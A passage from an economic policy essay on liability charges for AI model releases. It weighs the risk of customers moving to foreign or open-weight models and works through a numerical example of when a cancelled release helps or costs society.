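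### Customers who move elsewhere

If American models become more expensive or less available, some customers will choose foreign or open-weight models. The implant study found that US companies' patenting fell even relative to that of foreign companies, which had easier access to foreign suppliers. The US went from a trade surplus of $340 million in light aircraft in 1978 to a deficit of $800 million in 1992, although liability was only one possible cause.

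A charge of 0.1% of revenue would probably drive away very few customers. Approval delays and withdrawal orders are more likely to drive them away, because a business may need a replacement immediately. If customers switched to open-weight models, it would be particularly awkward for regulators, since nobody can recall the copies.

To limit this, a country could apply the same rule to every model sold there and make cloud companies responsible for the foreign open-weight models they host. This would protect domestic developers from unfair competition. But a cloud company that can't properly test another developer's model may stop offering it, just as the polymer suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Customers with their own servers could also still run the model.

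### When a lost release is a benefit

People who favour a high cost for flawed releases accept some delays because they want developers to fix faults before release. Galasso and Luo note that some loss to companies is necessary to deter defective products. If a release is profitable only because other people pay for the harm it causes, society is better off without it.

This argument is strongest when customers pay for most of a product's benefits. Suppose a model would earn its developer $15 million before extra testing and damages, and its flaw would do $40 million of harm. The developer would cancel the release, because testing and damages would total $21.6 million even with the best amount of testing. If nobody else benefited from the model, the cancellation would save society $6.6 million. But if the model also gave users or the public $20 million of benefits that the developer couldn't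 charge for, the cancellation would cost society $13.4 million.

Lowering the charge would let this release go ahead, but it would also weaken testing. A government could instead leave the charge at $40 million and give the developer a fixed grant of about $7 million. The developer would then have reason both to release the model and still to spend $11.6 million on extra testing. Officials would have to choose which products deserved the money, and some developers would ask for grants they didn't need.
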